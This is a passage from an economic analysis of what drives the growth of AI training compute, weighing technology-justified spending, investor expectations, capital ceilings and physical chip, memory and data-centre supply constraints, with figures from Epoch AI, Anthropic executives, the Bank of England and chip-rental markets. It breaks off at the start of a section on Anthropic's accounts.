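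Within the range where automation takes place, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Later shares are worth much more than earlier ones because tasks depend on each other. Even if AI supplies unlimited labour for some tasks, the remaining ones still limit the whole economy. With *GATE*'s default setting for this dependence, and with people staying in their old tasks, unlimited digital labour in 30% of tasks raises the economy's effective labour 1.7-fold. The gain is 4.1-fold at 60% of tasks and 35-fold at 90%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore brings a larger gain than the last, much as Altman claims.

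With rewards of this size, the planner invests long before AI earns much. In simulations from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025, because the planner gains so much by bringing full automation forward. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that the figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI would capture much of that under full automation.

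*GATE* also limits how fast the planner can turn money into machines. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers, so the price of hardware rises with the speed of expansion:

cost of the last unit = normal price × (1 + x)^(χ − 1)

Here x is the amount of new hardware bought in a period relative to the existing stock, and the length of the period is a parameter of the model. The exponent χ measures how steeply costs rise, and *GATE* uses values above 2. If χ is 3, a planner who adds half the existing stock in one period pays 2.25 times the normal price for the last chip, and one who doubles the stock pays four times as much as normal. So when many buyers raise their budgets at once, part of the money goes into higher prices.

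In *GATE*, spending also partly determines price-performance, because the planner can pay for hardware research. The model starts with $100 billion a year of this research and hardware efficiency growing 27.5% a year. Ten times as much research funding would raise that growth to only about 38%, and each gain makes the next slightly harder. The effect is weak in these settings, but it means that neither spending nor price-performance is a pure cause in the accounting split. Cheaper chips raise budgets, fast-growing budgets temporarily push up chip prices, and some of the money later makes chips better.

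As a forecast, *GATE* greatly overestimates AI budgets. Its simulation puts AI capex at 24% of world output in 2025, but actual capex in 2026 is about 1%. To make the model more realistic, Potlogea and Ho first assumed that investors capture only part of the benefit of research, which barely changed the result. They then added a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks. This lowered the best level of investment to around 15% of world output, still many times what companies spend.

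*GATE* cautiously concludes that the world may be investing too little in AI, and that its simulations are at least some evidence against a bubble. But it also lists reasons why investors might hold back, including expected regulation or taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work, and acknowledges that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. That last possibility deserves a good deal of weight, because the model assumes that enough compute eventually automates every task and that digital workers can replace people without needing robots. Most of the $25 trillion follows from those assumptions. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions and does not offer them as its own forecasts.

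The timing of spending also fits poorly. The planner commits about a fifth of world output to AI immediately, whereas real budgets have doubled or tripled every year for a decade. Growing confidence among investors could explain a climb, but the version with uncertainty doesn't produce one that way. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the optimistic and pessimistic possibilities look identical until AI has automated 30% of tasks, so the planner can't learn which is true before then. Actual investors revise their views with each new AI model and each quarter's sales.

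*GATE* adds to the case for technology by giving a reason why rational spending could run far ahead of income. It does not support any particular growth rate, and a planner who expects less from automation would invest far less given the same technology.

### Scarce data and rival developers

Both models assume that a developer who can pay for a larger run can also find enough data for it. Hao and Merrill consider the case where the supply of training tokens is fixed at D. The best model size is then fixed too, because extra parameters without matching data add nothing to quality. The run therefore needs a fixed amount of FLOP, and cheaper compute lowers its cost. The best budget is proportional to D²/E, where E is FLOP per dollar, so with no new data and E rising 1.37× a year, it would shrink by 27% a year.

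In that situation, better chips are a reason to spend less. Data would have to grow 1.8× to 2.2× a year to justify budgets growing 2.4× to 3.5×. Hao and Merrill say that current growth would "unequivocally" be too fast if runs are short of data, but this is true only if the supply of data grows more slowly than 1.8× to 2.2× a year, as the supply of natural text probably does. Developers can add to natural text with synthetic data and by training models on their own attempts at a task, both of which use compute to produce more to learn from. Whether cheaper compute raises or lowers budgets depends on how well such data replace human text at the largest scales.

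Hao and Merrill's company also has no competitors, and *GATE* has only the planner and no companies. Real developers lose customers to each other, which changes the value of a better model. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training and split $10 billion of income evenly, so that each makes $4 billion. If one raises its spending to $3 billion and its better model wins 80% of the customers, it makes $5 billion and its rival makes $1 billion. The rival does better by matching the $3 billion, which returns each company to half of the market with a profit of $2 billion. The two companies now spend three times as much for the same total income, even though each made its best choice at every step.

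The example leaves out the benefit customers get from better models and any resulting market growth. But it shows how competition can push total spending past the level that maximizes the industry's profit and, with stronger competition, past the level at which the industry profits at all. Competition also lowers prices, so the companies that paid for the training capture less of the value AI creates.

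Competition can also hold spending down. If competitors can quickly copy a new method, its inventor earns less from it and has less reason to pay for the research. Potlogea and Ho's adjustment for uncaptured benefits represents this effect, and in *GATE* it made little difference to investment. Neither model includes competition for customers. Hao and Merrill leave competition to future work, and the *GATE* paper lists it among the main omissions.

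Competition matters for the causal share because it can raise spending even when compute doesn't get cheaper. In the two-company example, spending tripled without any change in chips or algorithms. If much of the growth in training budgets has come from developers trying to stay ahead of one another, larger budgets are a cause in their own right, and the accounting share is closer to the causal share than the profit models suggest. Technology then still determines how much there is to win, while the number of rivals and the money they can raise determine how much of it they spend trying to win.

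## The view that spending depends on investors' expectations

A developer has to pay for a training run before it knows what the model will earn, so funding depends on forecasts. On this view, compute grows four- or fivefold a year only while investors, lenders and suppliers expect AI revenue to keep growing fast. If those expectations change, budgets could stop growing at any level, even while chips are still improving and companies could afford more, whereas under the ceiling argument they stop growing when money runs short.

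### From contract to sales

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that it takes a year or two to build a data centre or reserve capacity in one. The training run then takes another two to four months, and the model probably needs about a year on the market before the developer can tell from its sales whether it was worth the cost. A developer that signs a contract today therefore waits two to three and a half years to find out whether it was right, and by then it has signed at least one more.

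Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year. It spends 40% of its expected revenue on compute and uses a tenth of that compute for its largest training run, which now costs $400 million. It is signing contracts for computing capacity that will open in eighteen months. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, a dollar will then buy 1.66 times as much computation.

| Revenue forecast for eighteen months' time | Compute contract, per year | Budget of the largest run | Training compute compared with today |
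|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | 5.0× |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $800 million | 3.3× |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $400 million | 1.7× |
| $5 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | 0.8× |

The chips are equally good in every row. With the lowest forecast, the developer trains a smaller model than it does today, even though each dollar buys much more compute.

Price-performance depends less on investors' expectations than spending does. Engineers have already designed most of the chips that will go on sale in eighteen months, and research paid for during a boom takes years to reach the market, as Nesov pointed out. In *GATE*, research funding has only a weak effect on hardware efficiency. If the same relation holds for cuts, halving the funding would lower efficiency growth from 27.5% to about 25% a year. Developers still have to buy the new chips to benefit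 from them, and average performance per dollar barely rose until buyers switched to Blackwell. If spending accounts for roughly 60–80% of the growth in training compute, that share depends on forecasts, and most of the rest depends on engineering already under way.

### Buying too little or too much

Amodei explained Anthropic's choice to Patel by projecting its revenue. Annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year from late 2027, which Amodei counted as a $5 trillion commitment over five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew 5× a year instead of 10×, it would be $250 billion,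 a quarter of the yearly bill. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described the same choice in a podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A company that buys too much compute goes out of business, and one that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. Rao said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different results. Over two years, revenue grows 29-fold at 15% a month and 80-fold at 20% a month. Anthropic looks at several scenarios one to two years ahead, works out the compute each would need, and aims towards the top of the range. It also builds flexibility into its contracts and can use three makes of chip interchangeably.

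Patel thought Anthropic's caution contradicted Amodei's forecast. Amodei had just said that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably one to three years away, and such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He thought the delay might be one or two years and could imagine it lasting five. This exchange is better evidence for the expectations view than the bankruptcy arithmetic is, because Amodei accepts most of the case that technology justifies the spending but still limits Anthropic's purchases to what its sales might support.

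He also gave a simplified model of what happens when the forecast is wrong. In it, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers. The serving half brings in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want half as much as expected, serving them takes $25 billion of compute and brings in $75 billion. The developer loses $25 billion but has $75 billion of compute left for research. If customers want 50% more than expected, the developer's profit rises to $125 billion, but it has only $25 billion of compute left for research.

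So weak sales at first give a developer more compute for training, and the developer cuts back in its next contract. The extra compute may not help much, since Amodei thinks the gains from research spending grow only logarithmically. Rao said that when demand is unexpectedly high, Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

Both executives have an interest in presenting Anthropic as careful, because it needs outside money. Amodei has repeatedly contrasted the company with its rivals, and in December 2025 he suggested that some companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

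### Forecasts that were too low

Anthropic's revenue forecasts were too low. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that in 2025 the company projected revenue of $2.2 billion for that year and $12 billion for 2027, or up to $34.5 billion in an optimistic case. Its annualised revenue was $9–10 billion at the end of 2025 and reportedly almost $45 billion by May 2026. Annualised revenue exceeds a calendar year's total when sales are growing, but that difference alone can't explain a gap this large.

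Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that all the revenue predictions for OpenAI and Anthropic have been too low. He thinks the companies publish low figures so that they can beat them. If so, the published forecasts don't show what the companies expected when they ordered compute.

The shortage of compute at Anthropic is harder to explain that way. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in spring 2026 that the company's capacity was falling short of demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Amodei later said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate of about 80× a year. The company had planned for 10×. Anthropic had paid for the capacity it expected to need, so its internal forecast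 must have been too low as well.

Some expectations have also been too high, probably including Amodei's forecast of a run costing nearly a billion dollars in 2024. Heavy spending can also deter investors. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported weaker demand for OpenAI's shares because of how much it was spending on compute.

Past underestimates show that AI forecasts are not always inflated, but they don't make the next forecast safer, because companies sign larger contracts as their revenue grows. If a company has $10 billion of commitments, a 20% shortfall leaves it $2 billion short, which investors might cover. With $1 trillion of commitments, the same percentage shortfall is $200 billion.

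### Whether productivity can pay for it

A developer can beat its forecast by taking customers from a rival, but the industry as a whole has to earn its money from the gains AI brings to its users. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024), Martens, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, asked how large those gains would need to be and concluded that training costs were on an unsustainable path.

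The paper says that the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost about $1,000 in 2017, and that the leading models of late 2024 cost nearly $200 million. Using the growth rates of Cottier and colleagues, Martens projected that a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. The 2030 figure is somewhat higher than the $40 billion reached by extending the 2.4× trend from Grok 4. The computing infrastructure for one company would cost about $500 billion in 2030. With at least five companies competing, AI investment would reach $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035.

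Martens says the 2030 figure of $2.5 trillion is 7% of world GDP, but on the paper's own forecasts it is about 7% of world investment and less than 2% of GDP. The error exaggerates 2030 spending relative to GDP but doesn't affect the conclusion that the trend can't last, because the 2035 figure really is 160% of GDP.

The paper then calculates how large an economy would be needed to recoup $1 trillion of investment. It assumes that digital companies make up a tenth of the economy and that their AI raises productivity by 3% in the other nine-tenths, about twice the usual yearly gain. This raises GDP by 2.7%. If AI companies split the gain equally with their customers, they break even when the economy produces about $72 trillion. The advanced economies together produce about $75 trillion, so Martens considers $1 trillion a credible "choke-point" unless AI raises productivity by more than 3%.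 The paper cites estimates of the productivity gain ranging from at most 0.5% over a decade, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to nearly 10%, by Goldman Sachs.

This break-even test is stricter than necessary because it compares the whole investment with one year's gain. If companies recovered the cost over four years and the gain lasted that long, a gain of 0.75% would be enough. Even so, costs would soon exceed the gains if they kept growing 2.5× a year. After five years, costs would be nearly $100 trillion a year, while five years of 3% productivity growth would bring AI companies only about $5 trillion a year.

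Martens also gives reasons why spending might continue even if returns disappoint. No large technology company wants to be the first to cut back, and investors lower their valuations of companies that do. The United States and China both see AI as a military technology. A company's budget may therefore depend as much on what it expects its rivals to do as on the sales it expects.

Two years later, investment has grown at least as fast as Martens feared. Epoch AI forecast an annual rate of AI capex for 2026 close to the $1 trillion in Martens's break-even test, although part of it pays for serving customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was less than a twentieth of that sum.

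In July 2026 the Bank of England still saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, as EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reported. But that benefit comes from the spending itself and would end if the spending did, whereas Martens's test is whether AI makes other businesses more productive. Martens expected such gains to lag behind costs, because companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive. Slow progress by 2026 is therefore consistent with both the pessimistic and the optimistic forecasts.

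### The Bank of England's warning

Lenders now carry more of the risk that the forecasts are wrong. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns about the debt behind the AI boom, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives its main figures. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion, and warns that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

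The $4 trillion is the total of existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, not a loss (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The US Federal Reserve similarly found $3 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear as debt on the balance sheets of large technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). At the seven companies in the Fed's study, leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than debt.

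The Bank also calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales then depend partly on its own confidence in the developer, and outsiders may mistake those sales for independent evidence of demand. It is opaque because much of the borrowing goes through separate legal entities that hyperscalers support with leases and guarantees, so outsiders can't easily judge who would have to pay if a project failed.

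Spreading money across different AI companies gives little protection, because they all depend on the same forecast. The Bank of England's 2025 analysis *All chips in!* estimated that AI-related companies made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It noted that the expected earnings of chip makers, cloud companies, developers and data-centre operators all depend on the future of the same technology.

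The Bank warns that a crash could happen but does not predict one, and it also says that the boom is supporting global growth. In the week before its report came out, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices then partly recovered and the fall had little effect on other markets, so expectations can drop sharply for a few days without causing a wider crisis. The Bank is concerned about a more severe shock, in which investors who had borrowed to buy shares would sell other assets, such as government bonds, to cover their losses.

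### What a loss of confidence would stop

A sudden loss of confidence would have little effect on clusters that companies have already paid for. Their owners can't get the purchase price back, and the electricity is cheap by comparison. If a developer went bankrupt, the owner of its rented cluster would look for another tenant, probably at a lower price, so surviving developers could train models more cheaply.

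Companies would also still have to pay for much of what they have contracted for, unless they failed or renegotiated. Guarantees would add to the strain. They cost a hyperscaler nothing until a borrower defaults, but having to honour one would leave it with less money for its own projects just when lenders were becoming cautious.

New orders would stop first. The table shows how this would affect the world's stock of computing power within a year, using the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for flat budgets.

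| Spending on new chips in the next year | Stock of computing power after that year |
|---|---|
| Grows 1.7× as before | 2.4× |
| Stays level | 1.8× |
| Falls by half | 1.4× |
| Stops completely | 0.98× |

Even if companies bought no chips for a year, the stock would shrink by only 2%, because most chips in use are new. A spending cut would affect the largest training run more, since it usually needs a new cluster. Once the clusters already under construction were in use, developers could increase that run's compute only through one-time measures, such as training for longer.

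Developers that depend on outside money might have to cut training sooner than those that don't. The spare compute in Amodei's model is available for research only while the company can pay for it, and a developer short of cash would probably use it to serve customers instead. Postponing a training run would make it cheaper, since its cost roughly halves in two years if price-performance improves 1.4× a year.

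These effects all depend on a severe loss of confidence. Cost estimates for frontier runs come from a period of rising budgets, so they don't show how developers would behave in a slump. A small fall in expectations might not reduce spending. When developers want more compute than suppliers can deliver, as Anthropic did in 2026, lower forecasts would reduce unmet demand before they reduced chip sales.

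## The view that physical supply, not money, sets the pace

When developers want more chips than suppliers can deliver, a developer with a larger budget mostly gets chips that another would have had, and the total stays the same. That total depends on chip factories, memory makers, electricity supply and construction, all of which take years to expand. On this view, training compute grows only as fast as those suppliers allow.

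### Counting chips instead of dollars

The reader who objected to Nesov's forecast of a slowdown also offered a different way to divide the growth of training compute:

training compute = performance per area of chip × area of chips produced × share of those chips used in the run × length of the run

For the three years from 2025, the reader expected that performance per area would grow 1.35× a year, chip production 1.65×, and the largest run's share of the world's chips 1.5×, while the run's length stayed the same. The product is about 3.3× a year (the reader rounded it up to 3.4×), close to the 3.55× that Nesov found for the speed of training systems. The reader's growth rates are one person's rough forecasts.

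On a log scale, better chips account for a quarter of this growth. The other three-quarters come from producing more chips and using a larger share of them in one run, which together add about 2.5× a year. The dollar split attributes a similar share of the growth to spending, but it doesn't separate these two effects. Producing more chips adds to the world's computing power, while using a larger share in one run only diverts chips from other uses and is limited by the total supply.

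Later measurements support the reader's estimate of total growth better than the estimates of its parts. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity, which reflects both better chips and more of them, has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The reader's figures for better chips and higher production imply 2.2×. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The largest site has therefore grown about 1.3× a year relative to new capacity, compared with the reader's 1.5×, and world supply accounts for 77% of the site's growth on a log scale. The comparison is loose because a developer may use only part of a site for a training run.

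Suppose factories can make one million chips this year and ten developers each have $3 billion to spend on them. If sellers charge the highest price at which every chip sells, a chip costs $30,000 and each developer gets 100,000 chips.

| | Price of a chip | Chips for the first developer | Chips for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every budget is $3 billion | $30,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
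| The first developer raises its budget to $9 billion | $36,000 | 250,000 | 83,000 |
| All ten raise their budgets to $9 billion | $90,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If only one of ten developers triples its budget, it gets two and a half times as many chips, but if all ten do, they pay three times as much for the same compute.

Real suppliers are more flexible than this, and the sharp rise in spending on AI chips since 2023 brought more chips to market. The auction describes a period too short for suppliers to expand. That period may be a year for some parts of the supply chain and five years for others.

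In a shortage, much of the extra money goes to the seller's margin. Nvidia earned $111 billion from its AI computing products between February and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent about $52 billion on components in all of 2025. Even if Nvidia had paid for all of those components itself, they would have cost less than half of its revenue for the nine months. The rest also covered boards, assembly and research, so it overstates the margin, but it shows how far a chip's price can exceed the cost of its parts. When a shortage lets sellers raise prices, developers spend more without getting more compute. In the dollar split, this appears as worse price-performance, with no sign that chips were short.

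### Memory, packaging and wafers

An AI chip has three main parts that few companies can make. Logic dies, which factories cut from silicon wafers, do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed them data, and advanced packaging joins the two closely enough to work at full speed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

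Packaging was the first of the three to run short. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four US designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. By then, memory had become the bottleneck. The four companies took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

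Their large share of memory doesn't prove a shortage, because new US export controls had shut Chinese buyers out of the market. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped about seven million memory stacks to China. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three makers have effectively sold out, and that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. These offers also show buyers still think money can increase supply, even if the new lines will take years to help.

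Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Counting only the uncertainty in memory costs, the late-2025 share is between 60% and 67%. Part of the rise came from newer chips carrying more memory, not from scarcity. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200.

Prices for ordinary server memory are clearer evidence of a shortage. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an article by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, reported that in the first quarter of 2026 these prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. The memory shortage therefore reduced the supply of complete machines, even where AI chips were available.

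AI companies can get more logic wafers by outbidding other buyers, without waiting for new factories. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. But this source of growth is limited. If AI's use of wafers grew 1.65× a year while total capacity stayed the same, it would pass half of the total in about three years and reach all of it in less than four and a half. New factories will postpone those dates, but once AI uses all the capacity, AI chip production could grow only as fast as the factories do. The reader's estimate of 1.3× a year for long-run production growth assumes that this point has been reached.

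### What rents show

Chip rents reflect the current scarcity of computing power because they adjust faster than Nvidia's own prices. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 market participants each month, found that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many in the industry had expected rents to fall because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

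At those rents, a developer needed a 38% larger budget in March to rent the same compute as in October. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells detailed price data, so it benefits when customers think the market is tight. But in May, Epoch AI researcher Josh You gave a similar figure, with prices per chip-hour up about 30% in 2026, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely causes because both were adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

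SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10% in November 2026, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks. The head of one small cloud company said it had signed three- to five-year contracts at 20% below the average October rent. These figures cover different chips and contract lengths, so they may all be right.

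SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply, not weak demand. Nvidia is working with partners to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, most of it on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out on short contracts. New US export rules also freed up about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. If these are the main causes, the episode fits the supply view well, because rents rose while capacity was short and fell when more arrived.

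财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from a Chinese financial news agency, adds that more expensive financing and delays in building data centres reduced demand for chips. The building delays are a physical limit, since chips are useless without a powered building to house them. Chips can therefore go unsold while computing power is still scarce. More expensive financing is a limit on money, and the reports don't show how much of the fall in rental prices it caused.

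The average rent may also be a poor guide to the cost of frontier training. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising sharply, and that rents had fallen mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need fast connections. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But SpaceX was also looking to rent chips to run its Grok models, so that all the capacity it had kept at its Colossus 2 site could go to training. It would accept only GB300s that were already running. SpaceX had 3 gigawatts under construction and still needed chips immediately, which is good evidence that money can't shorten the wait by much.

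### How much of the world's compute the leading developers can take

Even if world supply grows slowly, the leading developers can increase their compute faster for some years by taking a larger share of it. You estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, other companies' cloud services and uses such as choosing which social media posts to show people.

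The estimate is firmest for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.25–2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to misstate it. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and You's estimate assumes that their AI labs use roughly half of it.

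The amount of compute in use worldwide is also uncertain. Manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in use, and if they take six months, about 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI then had between 20% and 30% of the compute in use.

You worked out how long the room for growth would last if two developers started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

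share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world capacity seems to have grown 2.6× in the past year, more slowly than You assumed. At that rate, the room for growth runs out more than a year earlier.

| Years from the start | Share if world compute grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.6× a year |
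|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | More than 100% |
| 5 | 84% | |

Two developers are unlikely to reach 80%, since Google and Meta earn most of their income from other uses of their chips and have little reason to give them up. If the limit is 50%, the two developers would reach it in a little over three years in You's scenario. They would also be competing with the other leading developers for the same chips. But owners sometimes give up chips for enough money. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor, all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

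After that, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. As in the ceiling argument, growth of 4× a year would require total AI capex to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. If capex instead kept growing at the hyperscalers' recent 70% a year and chips' performance per dollar improved 1.4× a year, new capacity would grow 2.4× a year, about the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024. That is below 4× but well above the 1.4× that Nesov expects when budgets stop rising.

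The supply view and the ceiling argument reach the same conclusion from the arithmetic, because physical production would have to grow much faster and someone would have to pay for it. They differ about the years before that point. Until then, a developer's larger budget buys compute that already exists or that suppliers were going to make anyway, so fast growth at the frontier is weak evidence of how fast the world can produce chips.

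### Longer waits for larger projects

Expanding supply takes longer for larger projects. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment in compute. The amounts in the table are the developer's total investment when it runs into each constraint, not the price of the data centre or factory.

| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Wait |
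|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These estimates are the basis of Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Large power plants in the United States have taken two to six years to build, while the power needed by the leading AI machines has doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Colossus, the largest machine of early 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. If that growth continued, the leading machine of 2030 would need nearly 10 gigawatts.

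Chip factories take the longest to build. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. To supply chips in 2030 or 2031, a factory needs funding by about 2026. The pace of supply therefore depends on the money companies committed several years earlier.

Epoch AI forecasts that longer waits will delay OpenAI's trillion-dollar stock of compute from about 2030 to 2035, which is a longer delay than the rule seems to imply. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, so reaching $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. Adding one year for each would delay the date by only about two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it lets the waits accumulate as the stock grows. The evidence that longer waits will cause a delay is much stronger than the evidence for the 2035 date.

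Growth has also been faster than the forecast's starting rate of 2.2× a year. OpenAI has committed $50 billion to compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Some projects have also moved faster than expected. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI's 2025 analysis put Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects it to be running at large scale by January 2028. Waits have not visibly slowed the largest sites so far. The next step is a harder test because it depends on memory plants and chip factories, which developers cannot build as quickly.

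### Whether capital is scarcer than chips

The opposite claim is that money is the scarcer input. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, sponsored partner content in The Information, reports on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. It also cites a total cost of nearly $7 trillion by 2030 if demand grows as the consultancy McKinsey projects.

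All three companies need outside money to buy chips before customers pay for them, so they gain if lenders see the business as safer. The executives argued that lenders underestimate how long chips stay useful and how many customers want them. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, weakened the headline claim when he said the difficulty can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem". Data centres take years to build and customers appear much faster, so a company has to line up sites, buyers and loans at the same time. Construction time is part of that problem however much money is available.

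Evidence from people with less at stake suggests that whether supply or money is the limit depends on the buyer. For most of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, the large AI developers and hyperscalers could borrow more easily than others, and they tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years. Smaller developers couldn't get chips on short contracts and lacked the credit to sign long ones. Capital was their bottleneck, but partly because chips were scarce. If chips had been plentiful, they would not have needed five-year contracts. Companies can also borrow on the strength of another company's credit. Nebius can do so because Meta promised to buy any capacity that Nebius fails to sell.

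Chips and buildings have limited the largest companies more than money has, but their own cash may not cover their expansion for much longer. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, these companies can keep expanding at the same pace only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings. Lenders would then help to decide how many chips and data centres suppliers build for the end of the decade.

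## Whether revenue is keeping up with compute spending

Developers can pay for compute out of sales or with money from shareholders, lenders and suppliers, and the four views predict different mixes. If better technology justifies the spending, a developer's revenue should grow at least as fast as its compute bill. If spending depends on investors' expectations, revenue should lag and outside money should fill the gap. The ceiling argument also predicts a gap, but with outside money becoming scarce as budgets approach the limit. On the supply view, developers would have money they couldn't spend on compute without paying much higher prices.

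### Anthropic's accounts

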